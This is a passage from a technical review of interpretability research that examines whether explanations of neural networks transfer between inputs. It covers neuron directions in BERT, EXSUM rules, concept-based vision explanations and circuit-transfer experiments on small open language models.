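Bolukbasi and colleagues also suspected that the top sentences had a common theme because they lay close together in that space, where neighbouring sentences tend to have similar meanings. They tested this by comparing the similarities among the top ten sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its own ten nearest neighbours. If the top sentences are close neighbours of each other, the two distributions should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions where people saw a pattern and 0.010 for the rest. The difference was statistically significant overall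 (p = 0.0004), but only in two of the four datasets taken separately, and both overlaps were small. The result supports the idea that closeness contributes to the patterns, but does not show that it accounts for most of them.

Some explanations did extend across datasets. The researchers divided the sentences in each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation, and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, compared with about 0.5% expected if the results in the four datasets were independent. Some directions therefore have a consistent meaning, but most steady trends found in one dataset will probably not hold in all the others.

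The guarantees that Yan and colleagues derived for explanations of neurons would not have prevented this mistake, because they cover only new inputs from the same population as the probing dataset, and Quora questions don't represent English as a whole. More Quora questions would only have made the song-title explanation look more secure. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an explanation on several datasets. This varied evidence can rule out a rival explanation that near neighbours can't.

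*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a later survey, links the result to earlier work that used BERT's representations to tell datasets apart. BERT is much smaller than current language models, and the main experiment covered only its final layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested repeating the experiment with other language models and with images.

### Writing an explanation down as a rule

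Nobody can check a vague description of a neuron, such as "song titles" for neuron 221, until someone specifies which sentences it covers and what the neuron should do on them. EXSUM, a framework that Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, requires such a specification for feature attributions. Each EXSUM rule defines which words it applies to and the range in which their attribution scores should fall.

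Zhou and colleagues measure the quality of a rule in three ways.

- Coverage is the share of words to which the rule applies. (This is a share of words, where coverage elsewhere is a share of instances.)
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the stated range.
- Sharpness is roughly the probability that the score of a word picked at random from the whole dataset falls outside the range. A vague rule with a very wide range has high validity but low sharpness.

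In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48. The rule drawn from this example predicts a score between 0.48 and 1 for every word more positive than "memorable". It covers 1.6% of words and has a sharpness of 99.8%, but it is correct for only 3.1% of the words it covers. To raise this validity to 90%, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which reduced sharpness to 28.6%. The widened rule predicts little more than that positive words seldom count against a positive review.

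The same sentence suggested that the model ignores stop words, such as "for" and "the", but a range from −0.05 to 0.05 was correct for only 64% of them.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether looking at more sentences helps. They wrote rules from 1, 10 or 30 film-review sentences and tested them on 1,910 others. Some rules started from a prior belief, for example that words with above-average positivity have above-average scores. Others used the middle 90% of the scores seen so far as their range. A third kind gave every word its own range.

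Rules from one sentence had low validity and varied greatly with the choice of sentence. With ten sentences, validity exceeded 80% only for stop words, when their range was taken from the scores in randomly chosen sentences. Rules based on prior beliefs generally did badly because the beliefs were wrong. Giving every word its own range did best, but with 30 sentences this produced more than 500 rules, and similar words often had very different ranges. These rules were correct for every word in the sentences used to write them, but much less often for words in new sentences.

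A selection method that deliberately picks varied sentences usually gave lower validity than random selection because it included too few common words. Varied examples are good for ruling out rival explanations, but they can give a misleading estimate of how often a rule holds. A random sample estimates this frequency better.

Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing nine rules from 300 sentences, and together the rules covered every word. On new sentences, 89.4% of words had scores in the predicted range (validity). Sharpness was 26.2%, meaning that a random word's score would have fallen in that range about 74% of the time, so the rules improved on guessing by about 15 percentage points. Even a careful summary of many explanations captured only part of what they contained.

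In another task, a model had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers expected a word that appears in both questions to have a similar score in each. A margin of 0.07 either way was enough for 90% validity on pairs the model labelled as different, but pairs it labelled as the same needed a margin of 0.18. A rule taken from one group would therefore have been misleading for the other.

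EXSUM tests whether a generalisation about attribution scores is true, but not whether the scores reflect what the model computes.

### Comparing explanations from two halves of a class

Writing rules in EXSUM takes a person hours. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, from May 2026, describes an automatic check that uses concepts such as "taxi" or "forest" instead of words or pixels.

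The method translates a vision model's internal representation of an image into the space that CLIP, another model, uses for both images and captions. Captions such as "a photo of a taxi" give the direction in this space for the concept "taxi". The method can then erase the concept by changing the representation until its score for "taxi" is zero, and check whether the predicted label changes.

One kind of explanation, called abductive, is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the label when the method erases all the others. For example, a zebra may be enough for the label "savannah". The other kind, called contrastive, is a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the label, as when erasing the zebra means the image is no longer labelled "savannah".

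The method explains a "behaviour", which is a set of images with the same true label and the same predicted label, such as deer that the model mistakes for cars. It finds explanations for each image and counts how often each one occurs. Generalizability@K is the score for the comparison between two random halves of these images, $A$ and $B$. It measures the overlap between the $K$ most frequent explanations in each:

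$$\mathrm{Gen@}K = \frac{|\mathrm{Top}_K(A) \cap \mathrm{Top}_K(B)|}{|\mathrm{Top}_K(A) \cup \mathrm{Top}_K(B)|}.$$

If the two halves share four of their top five explanations, the union contains six explanations and the score is 4/6, or 0.67. If they share three, the score is 3/7, or 0.43. When $K$ is 1, the score can only be 0 or 1.

The researchers tested CLIP itself and two older networks, ResNet18 and VGG19, on photographs of animals and vehicles and on satellite images, with $K$ from 1 to 5. In most cases, the most frequent explanations were stable between the two halves, and the scores were similar for correct and incorrect predictions. This much overlap is very unlikely to arise by chance, because there are thousands of possible explanations.

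Longer explanations tend to score lower, partly because the measure counts a near match as a miss. The number of alternatives also grows quickly with length. The 300 concepts used with ResNet18 can form 300 explanations with one concept, 44,850 with two and about 4.5 million with three. One search algorithm consistently scored high with one of the erasure methods, probably in part because it considered only explanations with one or two concepts. Comparing two explanation methods by this measure is fair only if their explanations are about equally long.

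Another search algorithm tests transfer directly by checking whether each explanation found for one image in the behaviour also holds for the others. For cars that ResNet18 labelled correctly, searching each image separately found an average of about 43 abductive explanations per image with one method of erasure. Testing the explanations from other images raised this average to about 548, so the separate searches had missed most of the explanations that held. An explanation may therefore still hold for a neighbour even if a fresh search of that neighbour returns a different one.

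A few explanations covered most images. The presence of "taxi" was enough to produce the label "car" in 86% of the correctly labelled car images. In every image of a deer that VGG19 mistook for a car, erasing any one of "traffic", "parking", "van" or "bus" changed the label. When the researchers mixed images from several behaviours, each explanation covered a smaller share of them, so the explanations did not simply hold for all images.

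Some of the most widely shared explanations make little sense. For satellite images of farmland that CLIP labelled correctly, the five explanations with the widest coverage included "fairy" and "coal". The model may use visual features that resemble these concepts, or the method may have produced wrong explanations. VGG19 had the most implausible explanations, and the researchers suggest that poor translation between its representation and CLIP's could be the cause. In one check on images containing wings, they translated VGG19's representation into CLIP's and back, and the measured strength of "wings" rose from 0.003 to 0.33.

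An error in the translation would affect both halves of the images in the same way, so a high Generalizability@K does not rule it out.

### Predicting the explanation of a new image

In *The Generalizability of Explanations*, Tan (2023) tested whether explanations follow a regular enough pattern for a second model to predict them. The second model was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then produces another image from the compressed version. Tan trained it to take a handwritten digit from MNIST and produce the heatmap that an explanation method had generated for that digit, then compared its predictions with the actual heatmaps for digits it had not seen.

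The learnability score is the average of three measures of agreement. One is the overlap between the most important 25% of pixels in each heatmap, and the others are two kinds of correlation. Random heatmaps score about 0.08 because a quarter of the top pixels match by chance.

Tan points out that learnability alone is a flawed measure, because a method that gave every input the same simple explanation would be easy to predict and would score very well without explaining anything. He therefore added a score for class separation, which is higher when the predicted heatmaps are more alike for two images of the same digit than for two images of different digits. The final score is the product of the two.

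| Explanation method | Learnability | Class separation | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 100 altered copies | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.47 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| LRP | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Random heatmaps | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The gradient had the highest learnability in this comparison but low class separation. Tan concludes that its heatmaps are too similar, which is a mild form of the flaw he describes. The test also gave a sensible result for LIME, whose score rose from 0.03 with 10 altered copies to 0.54 with 500.

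The added score doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a method returned one fixed picture for every image the classifier labels "3", another for every "4", and so on. The autoencoder could learn this easily, and the heatmaps would be identical within a predicted class and different between classes. The method would do very well on both parts of the test even if its pictures had nothing to do with how the classifier works.

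LRP scored poorly here, although it revealed the source tag on the horse photographs. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different models and datasets. But when heatmaps vary between images of the same class, they may be hard to predict because the model recognises that class in several ways, as the horse classifier did. In that case, the explanation method would score lower on Tan's test because of how the model works.

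### Stability under small changes

The smallest possible step from one instance to another is a slight change to the input. In 2018, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola studied whether explanations stay similar when the input changes slightly. Tan gives the condition in the form

$$\lVert e(x) - e(x + \varepsilon)\rVert \le L\,\lVert \varepsilon \rVert,$$

where $e(x)$ is the explanation of $x$, $\varepsilon$ is the change to the input and $L$ is a constant. A small $L$ means that nearby inputs must have similar explanations. Tan cites Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments as evidence that some explanation methods fail this condition. He objects that altered inputs may look unlike anything the model saw in training, and his autoencoder test avoids this by using only real images.

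A method can satisfy the condition perfectly and still be wrong. For example, a method that always highlights the centre of the image gives $L = 0$ for every model, including models that don't use the centre.

An explanation can also be correct but unstable. For example, the gradient can serve as the explanation for the model $f(x) = |x|$. It is 1 at $x = 0.01$, where raising $x$ raises the output, and −1 at $x = -0.01$, where raising $x$ lowers it. Both explanations are correct, but they differ by 2 over a distance of 0.02, so $L$ must be at least 100. The decision tree that Zhou and colleagues describe also has correct but unstable explanations. They add that explanations that change slowly are easier for people to understand, whether or not they are correct.

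Methods that make explanations more stable can hide such changes. SmoothGrad adds random noise to an input many times and averages the resulting explanations. For $f(x) = |x|$ and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the averaged gradients at 0.01 and −0.01 are about 0.08 and −0.08. The ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input falls from 100 to about 8. But 0.08 greatly understates the effect of a small change in $x$, since the output changes by as much as $x$ does. The average is small because it covers a wider range of inputs, over which positive and negative gradients nearly cancel out.

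In Tan's experiment, SmoothGrad raised the gradient's final score from 0.24 to 0.51. This improvement may come partly from removing meaningless noise and partly from blurring real differences between images. Neither the stability condition nor the autoencoder test can tell the two effects apart.

When the explanations of two neighbours differ, a researcher can investigate why by testing the model on both inputs. Suppose the explanation of one photograph highlights a source tag, while that of a near neighbour highlights the horse. If cutting out the tag changes the label of the first photograph but not the second, the difference between the explanations reflects a difference in what the model does. If cutting out the tag has the same effect on both, at least one of the explanations is probably misleading.

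## Circuit experiments: does one prompt's explanation hold for similar prompts?

Researchers can change a language model's internal activity as well as its input, so they can test whether the mechanism that produced the answer to one prompt also produces the answers to similar prompts.

### Attribution graphs for single prompts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model, responds to individual prompts. Each explanation is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the model's next token (a word or part of a word).

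A model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that uses 30 million "features" in place of the neurons. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method on an 18-layer language model.

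For each prompt, the replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. It also adds a correction wherever the features don't reproduce the original model's activity. Both differ from prompt to prompt, so strictly speaking, a graph applies to only one prompt.

In one example, the model is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. Some "shortcut" reasoning runs alongside this path. To check that Claude itself works this way, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features led it to name other state capitals, while suppressing the features that promote capitals led it to produce words that weren't capitals.

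They then made a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. It had the same structure, with California in the middle and "Sacramento" at the end. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the similarity of the two graphs, because a faulty method is unlikely to identify features that make the original model name the capital of California.

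The researchers also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features in the parts of the graphs that the languages seemed to share. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. Agreement is therefore 74% by activity and 37% by influence, so a researcher needs to choose which measure to use before counting.

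An explanation can also hold for prompts that look nothing like the original. The graph for 36 + 59 contains a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. Replacing this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. A search for text similar to "36 + 59" would probably not find that citation.

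Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their case studies from those successes. They call the case studies "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it.

If the same success rate applied to a prompt's neighbours, a researcher who graphed ten of them could interpret only two or three graphs. Leaving out the others would bias the count if the model handles those prompts differently. Lindsey and colleagues had this problem when they studied how the model writes rhyming poems. In about half of the poems, they found features for the rhyming word before the model started the line. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

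### One circuit per prompt

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. They used a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. John, whose name appears twice, is the subject.

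ACC++ focuses on attention heads, which move information from one token to another. A head takes information from a token when what earlier components wrote there matches information at the head's own position. The method works backwards from the answer.

1. Find the components that directly affect the model's score for the correct name.
2. For each attention head among them, split its input into the contributions of earlier components, and split each contribution into separate directions.
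3. Calculate how the head's attention would change without each piece, and remove the most important pieces until its attention to the relevant token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are called signals.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals, until there are none left to trace.

The circuit is the resulting set of signals, each with its sender, receiver and direction. For this task, circuits in GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, averaged 154 connections between 85 components. Franco and colleagues compare the circuits of two prompts using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the overlap measure used in Generalizability@K. If two circuits have 150 signals each and share 100, there are 200 different signals, so the overlap is 100/200 and the distance is 0.5. Two circuits with the same heads but different signals between those heads count as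 far apart.

The researchers then grouped the circuits by average-linkage clustering, which starts with every circuit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. The prompts used 15 wordings and two name orders, with either the indirect object or the subject first. The researchers analyzed only prompts that the model answered correctly.

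In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split into one group for each order of names, with no clear subgroups for wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording. The clustering algorithm was not given the name order or the wording, so it did not form the groups to match them.

A researcher who wants neighbours with similar circuits would therefore choose different prompts for the two models. For GPT-2 Small, a prompt with new wording and the same order of names is close to the original, while a prompt that only swaps the names is far from it. Wording matters more for Pythia-160M, so no measure of similarity based on the text alone could be right for both models.

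In GPT-2 Small, head (9,9) attends to the indirect object and copies it to the output, whichever name comes first. But the signals it receives in the two groups' typical circuits point in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative). In a prompt that mentions Jack, then Kelly, then Jack again, four earlier heads mark Kelly as the "second item in a parallel pair", and head (9,9) responds to that mark. When the indirect object comes first, this mark would pick out the wrong name, and the head instead relies on more general signals about words in parallel structures.

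Whether one prompt's explanation holds for the other depends on how detailed the explanation is. "Head (9,9) copies the indirect object" holds for both orders of the names, but "head (9,9) copies the second name in a pair" holds for only one.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the groups. One language model wrote the descriptions, and another judged whether they fitted new examples. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a description that did better than chance, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive but not conclusive. Also, when a signal comes from the feedforward layers, which sit between the attention layers, their method doesn't trace what caused it.

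The researchers also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of names and then by language, so an English prompt's circuit was more like a French prompt's circuit with the same name order than an English prompt's circuit with the names reversed. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

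### How researchers find and score a circuit for a set of prompts

Most circuit studies look for a single circuit for a whole set of prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Daking Rai, Mor Geva and Ziyu Yao tested how well such circuits transfer. They describe the standard procedure as follows:

1. Collect prompts that represent the task, and pair each with a corrupted version that removes the clue to the answer. For indirect object identification, this replaces the second "John" with an unrelated name.
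2. For every prompt, score every connection in the model by how much the answer would change if the connection carried its activity from the corrupted prompt instead.
3. Average the scores over all the prompts.
4. Keep the connections with the highest averages, such as the top 5%.
5. Ablate everything else and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains.

A method called E-Act measures the effects in step 2 by changing each connection in turn. EAP estimates them from gradients, which is faster. EAP-IG makes the estimate more reliable by averaging gradients along a path between the two prompts.

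The result of step 5 is the circuit's faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If $m$ is 3 for the full model, −1 for the fully ablated model and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75.

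A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on this measure, and 0 means it does no better than full ablation. Faithfulness can be negative, and it can exceed 1 if the ablation removes components that were working against the correct answer. When the full and ablated models score almost the same, the denominator is close to zero and the result is meaningless. Rai and colleagues excluded one pair of prompt sets for this reason.

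### Transfer between variants of a task

The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks and tested them on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model did badly. The tasks were indirect object identification, addition, completing repeated sequences and entity binding. In entity binding, a prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, and the model must name the object in a particular box. Each variant kept the task but changed one thing, such as the length of the list or the use of "Person X" instead of a name.

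For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They then tested the same circuit, unchanged, on another variant of the task. They counted the transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful there than that variant's own circuit by more than a noise margin. To set the margin, they repeatedly drew two random resamples of the test prompts and recorded the difference between their scores. The margin was the difference that 95% of these comparisons stayed within, typically about 0.06.

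| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Explanations transferred in both directions for only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%). But extending an explanation from one prompt to another requires transfer in only one direction, and 172 of the 272 one-way attempts (63%) succeeded.

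These figures aren't estimates for language tasks in general, because entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. The results also aren't independent, since each variant appears in several pairs. The differences between tasks are more informative. Sequence-completion circuits transferred every time, while only 3 of the 21 pairs for indirect object identification transferred both ways.

A circuit may transfer in only one direction for at least two reasons. One mechanism may include everything the other needs, or the two may be different but overlap. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on prompts with the subject first scored 0.55 on prompts with the indirect object first, nearly matching the 0.59 of their own circuit. In the other direction, the transferred circuit scored 0.52, while the subject-first prompts' own circuit scored 0.85. Franco and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt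 have clearly different circuits in this model, but a large enough circuit for one order can still work for the other.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. In all three models, circuits for indirect object identification failed to carry over when names changed to letters. In GPT-2 Small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, where the letters circuit scored 0.83, and the letters circuit scored 0.60 on names, where the names circuit scored 0.73. Other failures were much smaller. One entity-binding circuit in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.92 but counted as a failure because the variant's own circuit scored 0.98. The noise margin also leaves out some uncertainty because the researchers resampled only the test prompts and did not repeat the circuit search on new data.

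The entity-binding prompts also show how transfer changes with distance. Rai and colleagues listed eight objects and asked about the one in a given position, from the first to the eighth. The table shows how well the circuit for the first position worked for the other positions in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Position asked about | Faithfulness of the first position's circuit | Faithfulness of that position's own circuit |
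|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

The paper's main text describes this as a fall from 0.93 on the first position to 0.27 on the eighth, but in the full results 0.93 is the score of the eighth position's own circuit. The loss of 0.66 is still correct, but it is the gap between the two circuits on the eighth position.

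The first circuit's score declined slowly across positions 2 to 7, so someone who had tested only those positions might expect about 0.65 on the eighth. The actual score was much lower, which shows that a steady trend among near neighbours doesn't necessarily continue. The circuit for the eighth position, by contrast, scored at least 0.86 on every other position.

The circuits' connections changed more gradually. Circuits for neighbouring positions had a Jaccard similarity (1 minus the Jaccard distance) of 0.60 to 0.76, and those for the first and eighth positions had a similarity of 0.41. For comparison, circuits found from two halves of one variant's data had a similarity of 0.58, and two random sets of connections would have 0.026. The circuits for neighbouring positions were therefore about as similar as two circuits for the same variant, and even the first and eighth shared far more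 connections than chance would produce.

Overlap is a poor guide to transfer. The median similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Low overlap also doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Rai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which several circuits with little overlap could support the same task.

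### Circuits found on mixed tasks

Instead of testing prompts one by one, a researcher might pool a prompt with its neighbours, find one circuit for them all and check that it is faithful. Rai and colleagues show why this can mislead. They mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks that rely on different circuits, then looked for a single circuit. The results below are for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B.

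| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, although neither of the separate circuits worked on the other task. It was mostly a combination of the two, with 28% of its connections appearing in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither.

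This happens because the standard procedure averages the scores over all prompts. Suppose a connection scores 10 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt. Its average is 5, which still puts it above a connection that scores 1 on both. The most important connections for each task can therefore all rank in the top 5%.

The mixture doesn't have to be even. Rai and colleagues varied the proportions of indirect object identification and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 Small. When only 30% of the prompts were for indirect object identification, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of the circuit made for that task. At 40%, the two circuits were equally faithful.

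With EAP, two of nine mixtures didn't show the effect. In one, the separate circuits already partly worked on each other's tasks. In the other, which again combined addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

A circuit can therefore be highly faithful on a pool of similar prompts whether the model uses one mechanism or several. To find out which, a researcher can split the pool into parts that differ in some way that might matter, such as the order of names, then find a circuit on each part and test it on the others. A random split would give every part the same mixture of prompts, so the circuits will transfer well either way.

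### Grouping prompts before looking for a circuit

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. Their version of this approach, DCD-Cluster, works in five steps.

1. Score every connection in the model separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each prompt's set into 20 numbers that preserve the main differences between prompts.
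4. Group prompts with similar numbers.
5. Find a circuit for each group by the usual procedure.

In all three models, when the data mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. On GPT-2 Small, the circuits for groups of sequence-completion prompts were highly faithful on that task and scored close to zero on almost all prompts for indirect object identification. The circuits for groups of indirect object identification prompts showed the reverse pattern. Random groups of the same size produced circuits that worked on both tasks, as expected from mixed data.

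The method was less successful within a single task. It placed the two variants in different groups for all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. But the groups' circuits showed a clear division between the variants for only four of those seven pairs, and a weaker division for a fifth. Random groups showed a division for two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method's circuits were not consistently better separated than those of random groups.

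The researchers also gave the method the number of variants in advance for these tests. Without that number, it typically produced about ten groups when there were only two or three variants. The method also relies on the connection scores being right. Rai and colleagues therefore treat each group as a hypothesis and test its circuit on prompts they didn't use to find it.

There is also no settled way to decide which group a new prompt belongs to. Extending an explanation to a new prompt requires one, because the known prompts in a group don't determine which other prompts its circuit explains.

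### Paraphrased prompts

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) includes a check of whether an explanation still holds when the prompt's instructions are reworded, which is one of the smallest changes a researcher can make. The paper studies language models that grade text, for example by rating how similar two sentences are from 1 to 5. It covers five grading tasks and five open models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters.

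They first checked that their circuits accounted for the ratings. Starting from the model's activity on a corrupted prompt, they restored the activity of the highest-scoring connections and measured how far the rating returned to its original value. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. Restoring random connections recovered almost none of it.

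They then reworded the instructions, found the circuits again and compared the new circuits with the originals. The overlap was about as high as the overlap between circuits found on two halves of the same data. Only renaming the labels for the different parts of the prompt noticeably reduced the overlap.

The comparison between halves gives a practical ceiling for overlap. Circuits found on different examples differ somewhat even when the instructions are identical, so that much difference can't be attributed to rewording. If two halves have an overlap of 0.60, an overlap of 0.58 after rewording is a good result, even though it is well below the maximum of 1. Chance agreement is tiny, since two random sets of 200 connections from a model with a million would share 0.04 connections on average.

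Feldhus and colleagues looked for a new circuit after each change, so their experiment measures explanation agreement. A transfer test would keep the original circuit and measure its faithfulness on the reworded prompts. Each circuit also summarises a set of prompts, so the circuits for a few individual prompts could change a great deal without affecting the overlap much.

Changing the answer format had a larger effect than rewording the instructions. Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. For one task, the researchers examined 17 attention heads in the rating and yes-or-no circuits. Three heads appeared in both circuits, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the yes-or-no circuit. The researchers argue that the shared part computes the judgement and the separate parts turn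 it into an answer. An explanation of how the model judges sentences might therefore apply to both formats, while an explanation of the exact answer would not.

### What small open models leave unknown

The experiments that trace many circuits use open models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Gemma-3-27B. Most prompts follow templates, and the circuits explain a single token of the answer. These results don't show how often an explanation would transfer in a much larger model, or for a long answer to an unusual question.

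There are reasons to expect model size to matter, but they suggest different results. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same features for translations of a text more often than a smaller model did. If this pattern continues, explanations may extend across a wider range of prompts in larger models. But Feldhus and colleagues found that their larger models seemed to have several equivalent pathways for the same judgement. Circuits from different halves of the data contained the same components, but the connections between them varied more. In such a model, two circuits can share few connections even when the prompts rely on the same computation, so comparing connections is a less sensitive test.

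Direct testing also takes a lot of computation, because E-Act needs a separate run of the model for every connection. Rai and colleagues ran it on the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small and confirmed that a mixed circuit can work on two tasks. For the larger models, which have about a million connections, they relied on estimates from gradients instead.

Attribution graphs are available for a commercial model, but they hold attention patterns fixed. When Lindsey and colleagues examined the French prompt for the opposite of "small", one crucial step seemed to work by changing where the attention heads attend, which their method could not detect. The difference that Franco and colleagues found at head (9,9) also concerns how attention is directed. Two prompts could therefore have matching attribution graphs even if different mechanisms directed their attention heads to the relevant tokens.

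## Circuit experiments: controls and predictions that test the agreement

Two prompts can have similar circuits because some components matter for almost everything a model does. Before treating the similarity as evidence about one task, a researcher needs to know how similar the circuits of unrelated prompts are, and how much ablating other circuits of the same size harms the model's performance.

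### Components that recur in every task

Li and Subramani made these comparisons on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. They used five open models with 2.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, keeping the top 10% of the model's parts, and built the task's circuit from the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

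They did this at two levels of detail. Component circuits consist of attention heads and whole feedforward blocks, and a model has between 234 and 1,188 of these parts. Neuron circuits consist of single neurons inside the feedforward blocks, and a model has at least 229,376 of these neurons. The scores came from two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. RelP replaces the gradient with scores passed back through the model, as in LRP.

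Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated a task's own circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from ablating each of the other five circuits:

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

Here $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$, in percentage points, when the researchers ablate the circuit of task $B$. They also ablated randomly chosen parts from outside the circuit, matching the circuit's parts in number and type.

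| Circuits | Median reuse | Extra loss of accuracy compared with random parts | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

The extra loss is a share of the model's original accuracy on the task. By this measure, ablating the EAP-IG component circuits does far more harm than ablating random parts, but ablating another task's circuit does almost exactly as much harm as ablating the task's own. The harm therefore doesn't show how the model performs that particular task.

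In Gemma 2 2B, some of the agreement is unavoidable. The model has 26 feedforward blocks, and each component circuit contains 24 components. On addition prompts, an average of 23.7 of these were feedforward blocks. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22, whatever the prompts. The comparison with random parts is also weaker in this model, because too few feedforward blocks remain outside the circuit for a full match.

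Finding the same components across similar prompts is therefore weak support for an explanation if those components also appear in circuits for other tasks. For example, if the feedforward blocks that explain one addition prompt also appear in circuits for science questions, they would probably recur in the circuits of ten similar addition prompts even if the model added the numbers in several different ways.

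The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average similarity of only 0.23, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

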